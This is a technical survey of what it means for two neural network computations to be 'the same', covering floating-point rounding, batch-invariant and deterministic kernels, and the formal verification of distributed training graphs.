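# Standards of equivalence for neural network computations

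## What it can mean for two computations to be the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A program computes this function on particular chips, and engineers constantly rewrite the program to make it faster, spread it over more chips or move it to new hardware. After each rewrite, someone has to decide whether the new program still does what the old one did. If it does, engineers may call it "equivalent", "exact", "lossless" or "the same", but they use these words for standards that differ considerably in strictness. AI agents now do part of the rewriting, which makes the choice of standard more pressing, because an agent working towards a speed target can change anything the acceptance test doesn't check.

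Attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different positions in a text, is rewritten more often than most operations. It takes matrices of queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the width of the query and key vectors and softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For a text of N positions, a direct program stores all N × N scores. FlashAttention, the usual fast method, works through the keys in blocks instead. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far and a running sum, and rescales the partial result whenever it finds a larger score. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent revised an attention program for seven days without human help. The result ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had spent months tuning.

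Chen and colleagues gave a candidate zero points if it failed a check of numerical correctness against a reference, which is the computation the changed one is compared with. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which agents also wrote attention programs, counted an output as correct when it lay within a set tolerance of both the existing FlashAttention program's output and the result of a higher-precision calculation. One of its test set-ups also required a language model using the new program to write exactly the same text as before. These are different requirements, and others are possible, such as identical bits, the same formula, unchanged probabilities for every possible answer, or a model that comes out the same when trained with the new program.

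### The parts of a run

In a forward pass, the program feeds an input through the network and computes the output. For a language model, the output is a list of logits, one score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Sampling draws a token according to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. The draws depend on a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws.

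Training consists of repeated steps. In each training step, the program makes a forward pass, measures the error, computes the gradient (how the error would respond to a small change in each weight) and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. On a GPU, an operation such as a matrix multiplication or attention runs as its own program, called a kernel, and most of the rewriting happens one kernel at a time.

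### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each real number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round most real numbers. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) illustrates the common case with 0.1, whose binary expansion repeats forever, so the machine stores a nearby number instead. The size of the rounding error depends on the format. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format fp16 keeps 11 binary digits but cannot store numbers above 65,504, while bf16, also 16-bit, keeps only 8 but covers roughly the same range as fp32.

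Arithmetic rounds as well. In the standard model, which Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out in *CertiSum*, the computed sum of a and b equals (a + b)(1 + δ), where the size of δ never exceeds a small constant that the format fixes. With three decimal digits, for instance, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 and not 1253.4. The value of δ depends on the two numbers being added, so a different grouping of the same terms rounds differently at each stage and can end in different bits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has an extreme case, in which 1e20 stands for 10 to the power 20:

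```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

The example is in Python, which uses a 64-bit format where neighbouring numbers near 1e20 are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore gives 1e20 again, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The order of addition also affects less contrived sums. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 1e-10 and 1 and their negatives, whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

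Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and fast kernels split these sums into parts that they compute in parallel. The split depends on the sizes of the matrices, the number of GPUs, the type of chip and the kernel the software selects. On a shared server, it can also depend on how many other requests are running, unless the kernels are batch-invariant. FlashAttention's blocks regroup the sums too, so a rewrite for speed can change the bits of the result without changing the formula.

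### Five standards

| Standard | What it requires | A change that can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise identity | Every bit of the compared outputs is the same | Rearranging data in memory without touching the arithmetic |
| Exact-arithmetic equality (often "mathematical equivalence") | Both programs compute the same mathematical function if one ignores rounding | Computing attention in blocks |
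| Numerical tolerance | The outputs differ by no more than a stated amount | A cheaper approximation to the exponential function |
| Distribution preservation | Each possible output keeps the same probability, though individual samples may differ | Speculative sampling, in which a cheap model proposes tokens and a correction rule restores the large model's probabilities |
| Equality at initialization | Two networks give the same output for every input before the first training update, with nothing promised afterwards | Adding a layer whose contribution starts at zero |

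"Lossless" does not appear in the table because people attach it to several of the rows.

Whether a rewrite can reach the first row depends mostly on whether it changes the arithmetic. *An eightfold equivalence-preserving speedup of the JUNO OMILREC vertex and energy reconstruction* (2026) describes particle-physics software that its developers sped up with an AI coding agent. Moving code, changing the memory layout and changing the indexing all kept the output identical to the bit. Simplifying a formula or lowering the precision could not, so for those changes the developers bounded the difference from a frozen baseline. FlashAttention-4 does more than regroup sums. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the kernel replaces the chip's own exponential instruction with polynomial approximations. A polynomial is not the exponential function, so that step would differ from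 the attention formula even in exact arithmetic, and the two can match only within a tolerance.

Researchers who formally verify small networks use definitions that match part of the table. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) calls two networks f and f′ strictly equivalent if f(x) = f′(x) for every input x in the domain, and approximately equivalent if the distance between f(x) and f′(x) stays below some ε for every x. The solver works with real numbers rather than rounded ones, so strict equivalence is the same as exact-arithmetic equality. The paper also defines a weaker relation for classifiers, argmax equivalence, which requires only that both networks give the same class the highest score. The outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) meet this requirement because the second score is the highest in both. For a language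 model, argmax equivalence means producing the same token under greedy decoding.

### What a claim of sameness has to state

The name of a standard leaves much unspecified, so anyone who calls two computations the same also needs to say what they compared, over which inputs and settings, for how long, and whether they proved the result or tested it.

One can compare raw bits, tensors (arrays of numbers), tokens, distributions or trained models, and this choice can matter more than the standard of equivalence. Identical tokens are much weaker evidence of equivalence than identical logits, because many different sets of logits give the same token the highest score. Rhyner and colleagues state that they compare model outputs during inference, and losses, gradients, weights and the internal state of the training algorithm during training.

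Eleftheriadis and colleagues define equivalence over a network's entire input domain, while *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines it over a stated subset. Practical tests cover a list of cases, which can be too short. The agent of Oliaro and colleagues regarded a kernel as done after it passed all 40 test scenarios. A human then asked whether those scenarios covered the shapes and features that real software uses. On the operator's full test grid, the same kernel passed 52 of 58 cases, and its outputs for two features were off by 495× and 103×. The agent then fixed all six failures. Equivalence can also depend on settings, since a script that returns identical bits on every run may return different ones under another software version or on another GPU.

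Duration matters because rounding differences accumulate in algorithms that feed their results back in. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to these differences. Agreement over one forward pass is therefore weak evidence of agreement over a training run. Rhyner and colleagues showed identical training states over 200 steps, far fewer than the full training of a large model takes.

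Researchers test equivalence more often than they prove it. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026), language models rewrote formulas to reduce rounding error, and a computer-algebra program tried to show that the old formula minus the new one is zero. It succeeded for between 2.1% and 6.5% of the rewrites, and the others were checked at sampled points. The solver of Eleftheriadis and colleagues can prove equivalence, but in 2022 it could not handle even the networks commonly trained to recognise handwritten digits.

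Specifying all four parts usually narrows a claim enough to assess it. For example, Oliaro and colleagues report that their kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper chips is correct in 182 of 182 scenarios. This means that the output tensors from a single forward call agreed within a tolerance in those scenarios. The kernel does not compute gradients, so the result does not apply to training.

### Which standards imply which

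The standards do not form a single ranking with bitwise identity at the top and each standard implying those below it, even when every comparison covers the same inputs.

Bitwise identity implies agreement within any tolerance. It also implies distribution preservation, provided the bits agree for every possible random draw, or identical logits go into identical sampling code. Agreement under one seed is not enough, because a program that always prints the token the reference printed under seed 0 matches the reference at that seed but is deterministic. Similarly, bitwise identity implies equality at initialization only if it holds for every input, since two untrained networks can match on a thousand test inputs and differ on the next. Identical bits do not imply equality in exact arithmetic. The program (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 returns the same bits as a program that returns 0, although in exact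 arithmetic the first equals 0.1.

Conversely, two computations that are equal in exact arithmetic can produce different bits, as the two groupings of 0.1 and 1e20 do, and their results may not even be close. Goldberg applies the school formula for the area of a triangle from its three sides to a very flat triangle with sides 9.0, 4.53 and 4.53. The true area is 2.34. In arithmetic with three decimal digits, the formula gives 3.04, whereas an algebraically identical rearrangement gives an accurate answer. Probabilities can shift too. If the two groupings are used as a token's logit against a single rival with logit 0, the token has a 50% chance under one and 52.5% under the other. Two networks that are equal in exact arithmetic are also equal at initialization, again before rounding, if their formulas agree for all weights and both start from the same ones. Their bits are also identical when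 no intermediate result needs rounding. Rhyner and colleagues use this case for training in a 4-bit format, where 99.2% of the matrix-product entries they measured fit into fp32's 24 binary digits whatever the order of addition.

Agreement within a tolerance implies none of the other four. Under a tolerance of 0.01, the outputs 1.000 and 1.001 pass although their bits differ. A polynomial that closely approximates the exponential passes although it is a different function. The untrained networks f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.001 pass without being equal. Output distributions can also differ, most visibly under greedy decoding. If the top two logits change from 2.010 and 2.005 to 2.005 and 2.010, each has moved by only 0.005, but the winning token changes. Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. If program A agrees with B to within 0.01 and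 B agrees with C to within 0.01, A and C may be almost 0.02 apart. An agent that compares each of forty successive versions only with the one before could drift forty tolerances from the original, which is a good reason to keep the reference fixed.

Distribution preservation requires only that two computations produce their outputs with the same probabilities. Suppose two programs draw the same random number between 0 and 1. One prints heads if the number is below 0.5 and tails otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Both simulate a fair coin, but they disagree on every draw, so their outputs are not bitwise identical and they compute different functions of the random number. Similarly, adding 5 to every logit of a language model leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the logits now differ by 5, so they fail any tolerance below 5 and the standard of equality at initialization.

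Two networks are equal at initialization if they compute the same function in exact arithmetic at their initial weights. If they group their sums differently, rounding can make their outputs differ from the start, sometimes by more than a given tolerance allows. After the first update, they can compute different functions even in exact arithmetic. For example, a network that computes w·x with w = 1 is initially the same function as one that computes u·v·x with u = v = 1. If the first training step lowers w by 0.1, the same step lowers u and v by 0.1 each, so the first network now multiplies its input by 0.9 and the second by 0.81. If their outputs serve as logits, the resulting probabilities differ as well.

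## Bitwise identity: what has to be held fixed and what it costs

Two runs produce identical bits only if certain conditions stay the same between them. An engineer who asks for reproducible results may want identical output from a rerun on an idle machine, from a busy server, from eight GPUs instead of one, or after a software update. A program can meet only some of these demands.

| Property | What may change between the runs | Why the bits can differ without it |
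|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Nothing | Parallel cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish |
| Batch invariance | The other requests that the server processes at the same time | The kernel divides its sums differently for different batch sizes |
| Invariance to the number of GPUs | How many GPUs share each weight matrix | The GPUs' partial sums combine in a different grouping |
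| Invariance to hardware and software | The type of GPU, the library, the compiler or the driver | A different instruction or kernel adds and rounds in its own way |

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) define batch invariance in *God Does Not Play Dice*. Let K(B)ᵢ be a kernel's output for the input at position i in batch B. The kernel is batch-invariant if, on the same hardware and software, K(B)ᵢ and K(B′)ⱼ agree in every bit whenever the input at position i in B is the same as the input at position j in B′. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a weaker property, position invariance, which only requires that an input give the same bits at every position in batches of one fixed size. The matrix kernels in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library, are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

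### Why a forward pass can repeat exactly and still depend on the batch

As Thinking Machines pointed out, a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds, so the order in which GPU cores finish does not usually explain why its outputs vary, though it is often blamed. A GPU has many cores working in parallel (114 on one version of NVIDIA's H100), and in an atomic add, several of them add their results to one total. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but not in which order, so the result can vary. The forward pass can avoid atomic adds because a large batch gives every core complete sums to compute. For a smaller batch, a kernel can add 100 numbers as five sums of 20 and then combine the five in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU therefore gives the same bits every time. The backward pass, which computes the gradients,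 can vary because common programs for the gradient of attention do use atomic adds.

The same matrix multiplication can still give a row different results depending on how many other rows are in the batch. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows including that one by the same matrix. The two results for the row differed by up to 1,669.25, although each calculation repeats exactly when rerun. The inputs exaggerate the effect because the individual products reach a million in size and mostly cancel, which makes the rounding errors unusually large.

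On a shared server, the number of rows depends on how many people are sending requests at that moment. The server would repeat everything exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches. A user who sends one prompt twice has no control over the other requests, so the output varies for no reason the user can see.

### How the batch size changes the order of addition

Three operations in the forward pass add up long lists of numbers, and each of them can do it differently for different batch sizes.

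RMSNorm divides the vector that represents a token by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so it needs one sum per token. If there are at least as many tokens as cores, each core can handle whole tokens. If there are fewer, a fast kernel uses the otherwise idle cores by splitting each token's sum over several cores and combining the parts, which changes how the additions are grouped. Thinking Machines' simplest remedy is never to split the sum. This leaves some cores idle for small batches, but the operation takes little time on those anyway.

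For a matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which computes the complete sum for every entry in it. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 entries in tiles of 128 × 128 has only 64 tiles, so 50 of an H100's 114 cores would stay idle. Libraries then often switch to split-K, which divides each sum among several cores. The batch size can also affect which instruction the kernel uses. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix arithmetic, process a whole tile at a time, and instructions for different tile sizes can group the additions differently. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. Thinking Machines compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size.

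Attention also sums over earlier tokens, whose keys and values the server stores in the KV cache. The result must not depend on how much of the text is already cached. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and processes cached and new tokens separately. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, five in total, but only four if it processes all 128 tokens together. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts removes this difference.

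A harder problem arises while the model generates text. Each request then has only one new token at a time, which is too little work to divide among the GPU's cores, so kernels also split the sum over the keys. The usual scheme divides the keys evenly into as many parts as it takes to keep the GPU busy, for instance 1,000 keys into four parts of 250. A busier server needs fewer parts, so the grouping changes with the load. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of each part. With parts of 256, 1,000 keys always divide into 256, 256, 256 and 232.

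### A thousand greedy completions

Thinking Machines measured the effect on text by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

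The company measured speed on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The batch-invariant kernels increased this to 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced it to 42 seconds, 1.6 times the standard time. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

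For matrix multiplication alone, Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tested the same kernels on matrix sizes from Llama-3.1-8B. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below cuBLAS's peak of 527 trillion. They attribute the gap to the kernel's lack of split-K and to hardware features it does not use. A batch-invariant kernel could use those features, so that part of the gap is due to engineering rather than batch invariance.

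### What other configuration changes do to greedy outputs

Users who rerun a published benchmark often have different hardware from the original authors. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

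The largest effect appeared on AIME'24, a set of 30 math competition problems. In bf16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens per problem. With that standard deviation in accuracy, the highest and lowest of the twelve values must have been at least 17 points apart. Papers that cite this result usually understate it by saying that accuracy varied "by up to 9%".

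The small test exaggerates the instability, however, because each problem counts for 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere between configurations. The changes in wording evidently had little net effect on the number of correct answers. When Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over 64 random answers to each AIME problem instead of using one greedy answer, the standard deviation also fell, to 0.37 points, this time over six configurations.

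The answers diverge where the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is very small. In one of the paper's examples, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue from different text, and the rest of their answers can differ widely.

Running everything in fp32 reduced the standard deviation on AIME'24 to zero for this model, and only 2.2% of the answers on MATH500 still diverged. The logits can still differ in their last digits, so fp32 does not make the computations bitwise identical, but the differences are rarely large enough to change the order of the top two tokens. Fp32 takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 just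 before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same result on a different number of GPUs. Large models often run with tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. Take a layer that multiplies an input X by a weight matrix W. If each GPU holds some of the columns of W, it can compute complete entries of the product, and the number of GPUs does not affect any sum. If each GPU holds some of the rows, it has only a part of every sum, and C GPUs have to add their parts together:

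XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Serving programs split some layers by columns and others by rows, because a layer split by columns leaves its output in the form that a layer split by rows needs. Suppose one entry of the product is the sum of four parts, p₁ to p₄. A single GPU typically computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, whereas two GPUs compute (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄).

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) removes the difference with tree-based invariant kernels. These kernels always add the parts in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A single GPU computes all of (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). With two GPUs, each computes one bracket. With four, each starts with one part, and they exchange results in the same pattern. The tree of additions is the same in all three cases.

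The team tested Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 with fixed random seeds, on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to exactly 1. Batch-invariant kernels alone kept the output constant across batch sizes only on one or two GPUs. Had they done so on all four numbers of GPUs, the average would have been at most four. The likely cause is the order in which partial sums from different GPUs are added, which can change the total only when there are more than two. Gond and colleagues note that in the classical method of exchange, which passes data around a ring, this order depends on a token's position in the batch.

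On four GPUs, inference with the complete set of invariant kernels took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary bf16 inference. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the increase and the tree for another 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues describe their matrix kernel as a demonstration that still lacks several standard optimisations.

### Different chips and software versions

Software makers usually limit their promises of determinism to a fixed environment. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the conditions. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, the neural network framework, covers only one release on one platform. Intel's mathematical library oneMKL gives bitwise identical results only with the same executable, the same set of processor instructions and the same number of threads, and Intel warns that fixing the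 instruction set can more than halve the speed. A driver update may also change the rounding in an unchanged program, because a GPU driver sometimes translates the program into machine code when it loads.

One way to get the same bits on different chips is to use only operations whose rounding is set by a standard. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which combines this restriction with batch-invariant kernels. ReproFuse does all its arithmetic with fused multiply-adds, which compute a × b + c and round once, as the IEEE floating-point standard specifies. Tensor-core instructions have no such public definition.

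Yang and colleagues instead worked out how cuBLAS adds, so that another program can imitate it. According to their measurements, a tensor-core instruction in 16-bit formats adds a fixed number of products to the running total and rounds once. The bits of the result therefore depend on that number and on any division of the sum among cores. They don't depend on the size of the output tiles or the timing of data loading, so engineers can tune these for speed without losing bitwise identity.

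To find where cuBLAS divides a sum, the team fills the input with zeros, except for 1024, −1024 and the tiny number r = 2⁻¹⁵. Just above 1024, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 2⁻¹³ apart, so 1024 + r rounds back to 1024. Suppose a library adds eight terms in two groups of four, with r as the first term. If 1024 and −1024 are the second and third terms, r is lost when 1024 is added to it, and the total is 0. If they are the fifth and sixth, they cancel within their own group and the total is r. The team can therefore locate the boundary by moving the pair one step at a time until the total changes from 0 to r. For a sum of 576 terms on NVIDIA's GB300 chip, this method showed that cuBLAS split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

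With many such measurements, Yang and colleagues wrote matrix kernels that return the same bits as cuBLAS on three types of NVIDIA chip. They tested the kernels on 110,813 random matrix shapes and report a match in every case except those affected by a bug in cuBLAS. For larger multiplications, the kernels reached 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels generated by PyTorch's compiler, which can add in any order, reached 61–88%. Fixing the order of addition therefore caused little of the slowdown relative to cuBLAS.

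### Identical tokens from ordinary kernels

A server can also produce repeatable text without using batch-invariant kernels for every operation. Gond and colleagues observed that a greedy output usually matches its reference for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matches it at all after the first difference. Their system, LLM-42, therefore generates text with fast ordinary kernels and checks it at intervals.

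Suppose the token T₀ is already settled and the fast kernels have proposed the next three. LLM-42 then reruns T₀ and the three proposals through the same model, in a pass that always contains the same total number of tokens. Because most kernels are position-invariant, this fixed size is enough to make the rerun repeatable. The rerun produces its own versions of the three tokens, plus one more. If all three proposals match, LLM-42 accepts them and the extra token. If the second proposal is the first to differ, LLM-42 keeps the first, takes the second from the rerun, and discards the third. It also overwrites the stored keys and values with those from the rerun, because the two sets can differ slightly even when the tokens match. Each rerun settles at least one new token, so generation always advances.

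Longer intervals between checks make the checks more efficient but waste more work when a token differs. LLM-42 recomputed 6.81% of the tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256. The system therefore checks short stretches of several requests together.

This approach saves the most time when only a few users need repeatable answers. In one test, SGLang, another serving program, generated 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of those requests required a deterministic answer, SGLang had to use batch-invariant kernels for all 11 and slowed to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 generated 911 under the same conditions. Even when every request was deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. However, the guarantee applies to only one type of GPU.

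*CoRun* (2026) avoids the second pass by always giving the model inputs of the same size. It processes each prompt separately and pads the batches during generation, so position-invariant kernels are again enough. A few operations still need special treatment, including the split over keys in attention.

The most recent results suggest that batch invariance itself need not slow inference much. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving program chooses a kernel and its settings according to the batch. Their system fixes the few values on which this choice depends. For two models on several GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, whereas those programs' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

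### A deterministic training stack

Training adds a backward pass, whose atomic adds can make results vary between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family for which DeepSeek made both the forward and backward passes deterministic. DeepSeek also wanted training and text generation to produce identical bits, which matters in reinforcement learning, where one engine generates the text and another trains the model on it.

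For the forward pass, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and stopped using split-K in most places. It reports that other optimisations let the new kernels match or exceed the speed of split-K in most major cases. Attention during generation uses two kernels. One computes each sequence on a single core, which works well as long as there are enough sequences to fill the GPU. The other spreads each sequence over several cores to finish the last few sequences quickly, and adds values in the same order as the first. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible.

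In the backward pass, each core now collects its part of the attention gradient in a separate area of memory, and a final step adds these parts in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V4 also has layers with many "experts", small subnetworks of which each token uses only a few. In these layers, several GPUs used to write to the same memory without a fixed order, so the order of the data could change between runs. The new version fixes the order of the tokens beforehand. One matrix multiplication has only 24 output columns and would be too slow without split-K, so DeepSeek still splits it, but writes out each part separately and then adds the parts in a fixed order.

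Bitwise identity is mainly useful for finding faults. If the error suddenly jumps during a training run, for example, engineers can repeat the run exactly and examine the step where the trouble began. Without determinism, the problem might not reappear.

### Bitwise comparison as a test

When two programs are supposed to give the same bits, testing them requires no tolerance. Any difference is a failure, and debugging can start at the first operation whose output differs. OpGuard, which Ziming Zhou and colleagues presented in 2026, uses bitwise alignment to debug the training of large models in production. Bao and colleagues cite it as evidence that exact agreement makes it easier to find the operation where two runs diverge. DeepSeek compares kernels in a similar way, and configured its kernel compiler so that the output can match hand-written programs bit for bit.

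The test also suits coding agents, because they can't pass it with an approximation that happens to fall within a tolerance. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a complete training program for a specific model and set of machines, without human help. The system first runs an existing program, the "golden reference", and records its intermediate results at several anchor points. The agent must reproduce all of these results exactly before it may try any optimisation that changes the arithmetic.

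Bao and colleagues apply the idea to batch invariance. They examined kernels that other teams' agents had written and released, and found 83 that process batches of independent inputs. In 19 of these, the output bits for the same input changed with the batch it was in. One attention kernel split its sum into a number of parts that depended on the batch size. By its formula, a long text on its own gets 64 parts, but the same text in a batch of eight similar ones gets 9. Such a kernel can easily pass a test that compares its output with a reference within a tolerance.

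The team then added two checks to three kernel-writing agents. One reads the source code and rejects a kernel if the batch size affects how the kernel divides a sum. The other runs the same input in batches of different sizes and compares the bits. Among the kernels that passed the ordinary correctness test, the share without a known violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup. One agent lost about 14% of its speedup, while another produced slightly faster kernels than before.

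### What a match leaves open

A bitwise test covers only the inputs and settings tried. On a set of 200 kernels, Bao and colleagues found that running them in different batches exposed only 55% of the known violations, while reading the code exposed 83% and both checks together 92%. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that compares two compiled kernels without running them. For each output, it reconstructs the tree of additions and other operations, ignoring the order of the two numbers in a single addition because a + b equals b + a even after rounding. If the trees match, the kernels return the same bits for every input. The team checked 51,152 compiled versions on one chip, and running them on the hardware confirmed every match that the program had certified. However, the program can fail to match two kernels that are equivalent.

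Identical bits also don't show that the result is right. A faulty kernel can produce the same wrong output every time, and a new kernel that matches a faulty reference has the same fault. For example, a perfect bitwise copy of cuBLAS would have to include the bug that Yang and colleagues found in it. This is why Bao and colleagues test correctness separately from batch invariance.

At the same time, the standard rejects many harmless changes and even some improvements. If a kernel adds 4,096 numbers one after another, the first number goes through 4,095 roundings. Adding them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, puts each number through only 12 and usually gives a more accurate total, but a bitwise comparison with the old kernel would still fail. ForgeTrain therefore drops the requirement once the agent has matched the reference exactly in the first stage. The agent may then reorder additions for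 speed, as long as training quality stays on a par with the reference.

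## Proofs of mathematical equivalence that leave out rounding

A "mathematically equivalent" rewrite meets the standard of exact-arithmetic equality, meaning that it would give the same output as the reference for every input if there were no rounding. The closed division of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of how quickly systems train standard models, allows entrants to reorganise the reference model's computation only if it stays mathematically equivalent.

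A proof of this kind can also settle whether two programs' results differ only because of rounding. If the programs differ even in exact arithmetic, rounding can't be the whole explanation. Numerical tests often leave this open, because rounding alone makes results differ slightly between one GPU and many, and a bug can look much the same. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers and users of Megatron-LM, a library for training large models, needed months of discussion to pin down an error in how it scaled the loss.

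### A matrix multiplication on two devices

Tensor parallelism relies on an equality of this kind when it splits a weight matrix W by rows, so that two devices compute XW as X₁W₁ + X₂W₂. If the first device holds the first m of the n rows of W and the matching columns of X, then for any row i and column j:

```
(XW)[i,j] = sum of x[i,k]·w[k,j] for k = 1 … n
          = (sum for k = 1 … m) + (sum for k = m+1 … n)
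          = (X₁W₁)[i,j] + (X₂W₂)[i,j]
```

For example, with the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (5, 6, 7, 8), the first device computes 5 + 12 = 17 and the second computes 21 + 32 = 53. The total is 70, as on a single device. The proof regroups a sum, which can change the rounding, so it doesn't establish that the results match bit for bit.

Small mistakes in such a split can change the function itself. If the layer also adds a bias of 10, the correct result is 80, but two devices that both add the bias before combining their results get 90. The devices must also combine their results before they apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, partial results of 3 and −5 add up to −2, which ReLU turns into 0. If each device applies ReLU first, the total is 3.

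### Rewrite rules and equality saturation

A large model contains thousands of such steps, so researchers have automated the proofs. Their tools represent each program as a computation graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the tensors passed between them. A rewrite rule is a pair of patterns of operations that always give the same result, like the two sides of the matrix identity above.

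The order in which a tool applies its rules can matter. In the expression (a × 2) / 2, a tool that first replaces a × 2 with a bit shift can no longer cancel the two 2s. Equality saturation avoids this because each rule adds new expressions without deleting old ones. The expressions are stored in an e-graph, which groups those known to be equal into classes. When the rules produce nothing new, the tool checks whether the outputs of the two programs are in the same class.

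*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a tool called Scalify, which compares a model's graph for one device with its graph for many. For the split multiplication, Scalify starts from the fact that each device holds a part of X and the matching part of W. A rule then marks each device's product as partial, meaning that the true product is the sum of all the devices' products. Another rule removes the mark after an all-reduce, the operation that adds the devices' tensors and gives every device the total. If the all-reduce is missing, a later addition receives a partial tensor and no rule applies. Scalify reports the first operations that it could not verify although it had verified their inputs. These are usually close to the mistake.

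Rearranged tensors need separate treatment, because two tensors can have the same shape but hold their entries in a different order. For instance, reading a table with two rows and three columns by rows gives the same six numbers as reading it by columns, but in a different order. An old bug of this type in one of Amazon's frameworks confused the order of sequences and tokens in the output of attention. Scalify tracks the axes symbolically and finds which rearrangement, if any, would make the two tensors match.

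The e-graph for a whole model becomes too large, so Scalify cuts the graph at the boundaries between layers and reuses its result when a later layer has the same structure. Without the cuts, it ran out of resources even on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models tested.

### Checking a complete training step

Scalify's published tests cover only inference. TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, checks a plan for a complete training step, including the backward pass and the combination of gradients from different GPUs. It replaces the numbers in each tensor with symbols that stand for arbitrary real numbers, and writes the outputs of the one-device and many-device versions as formulas. A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that would make the formulas differ. If it can show that none exist, the two versions give equal outputs for every input.

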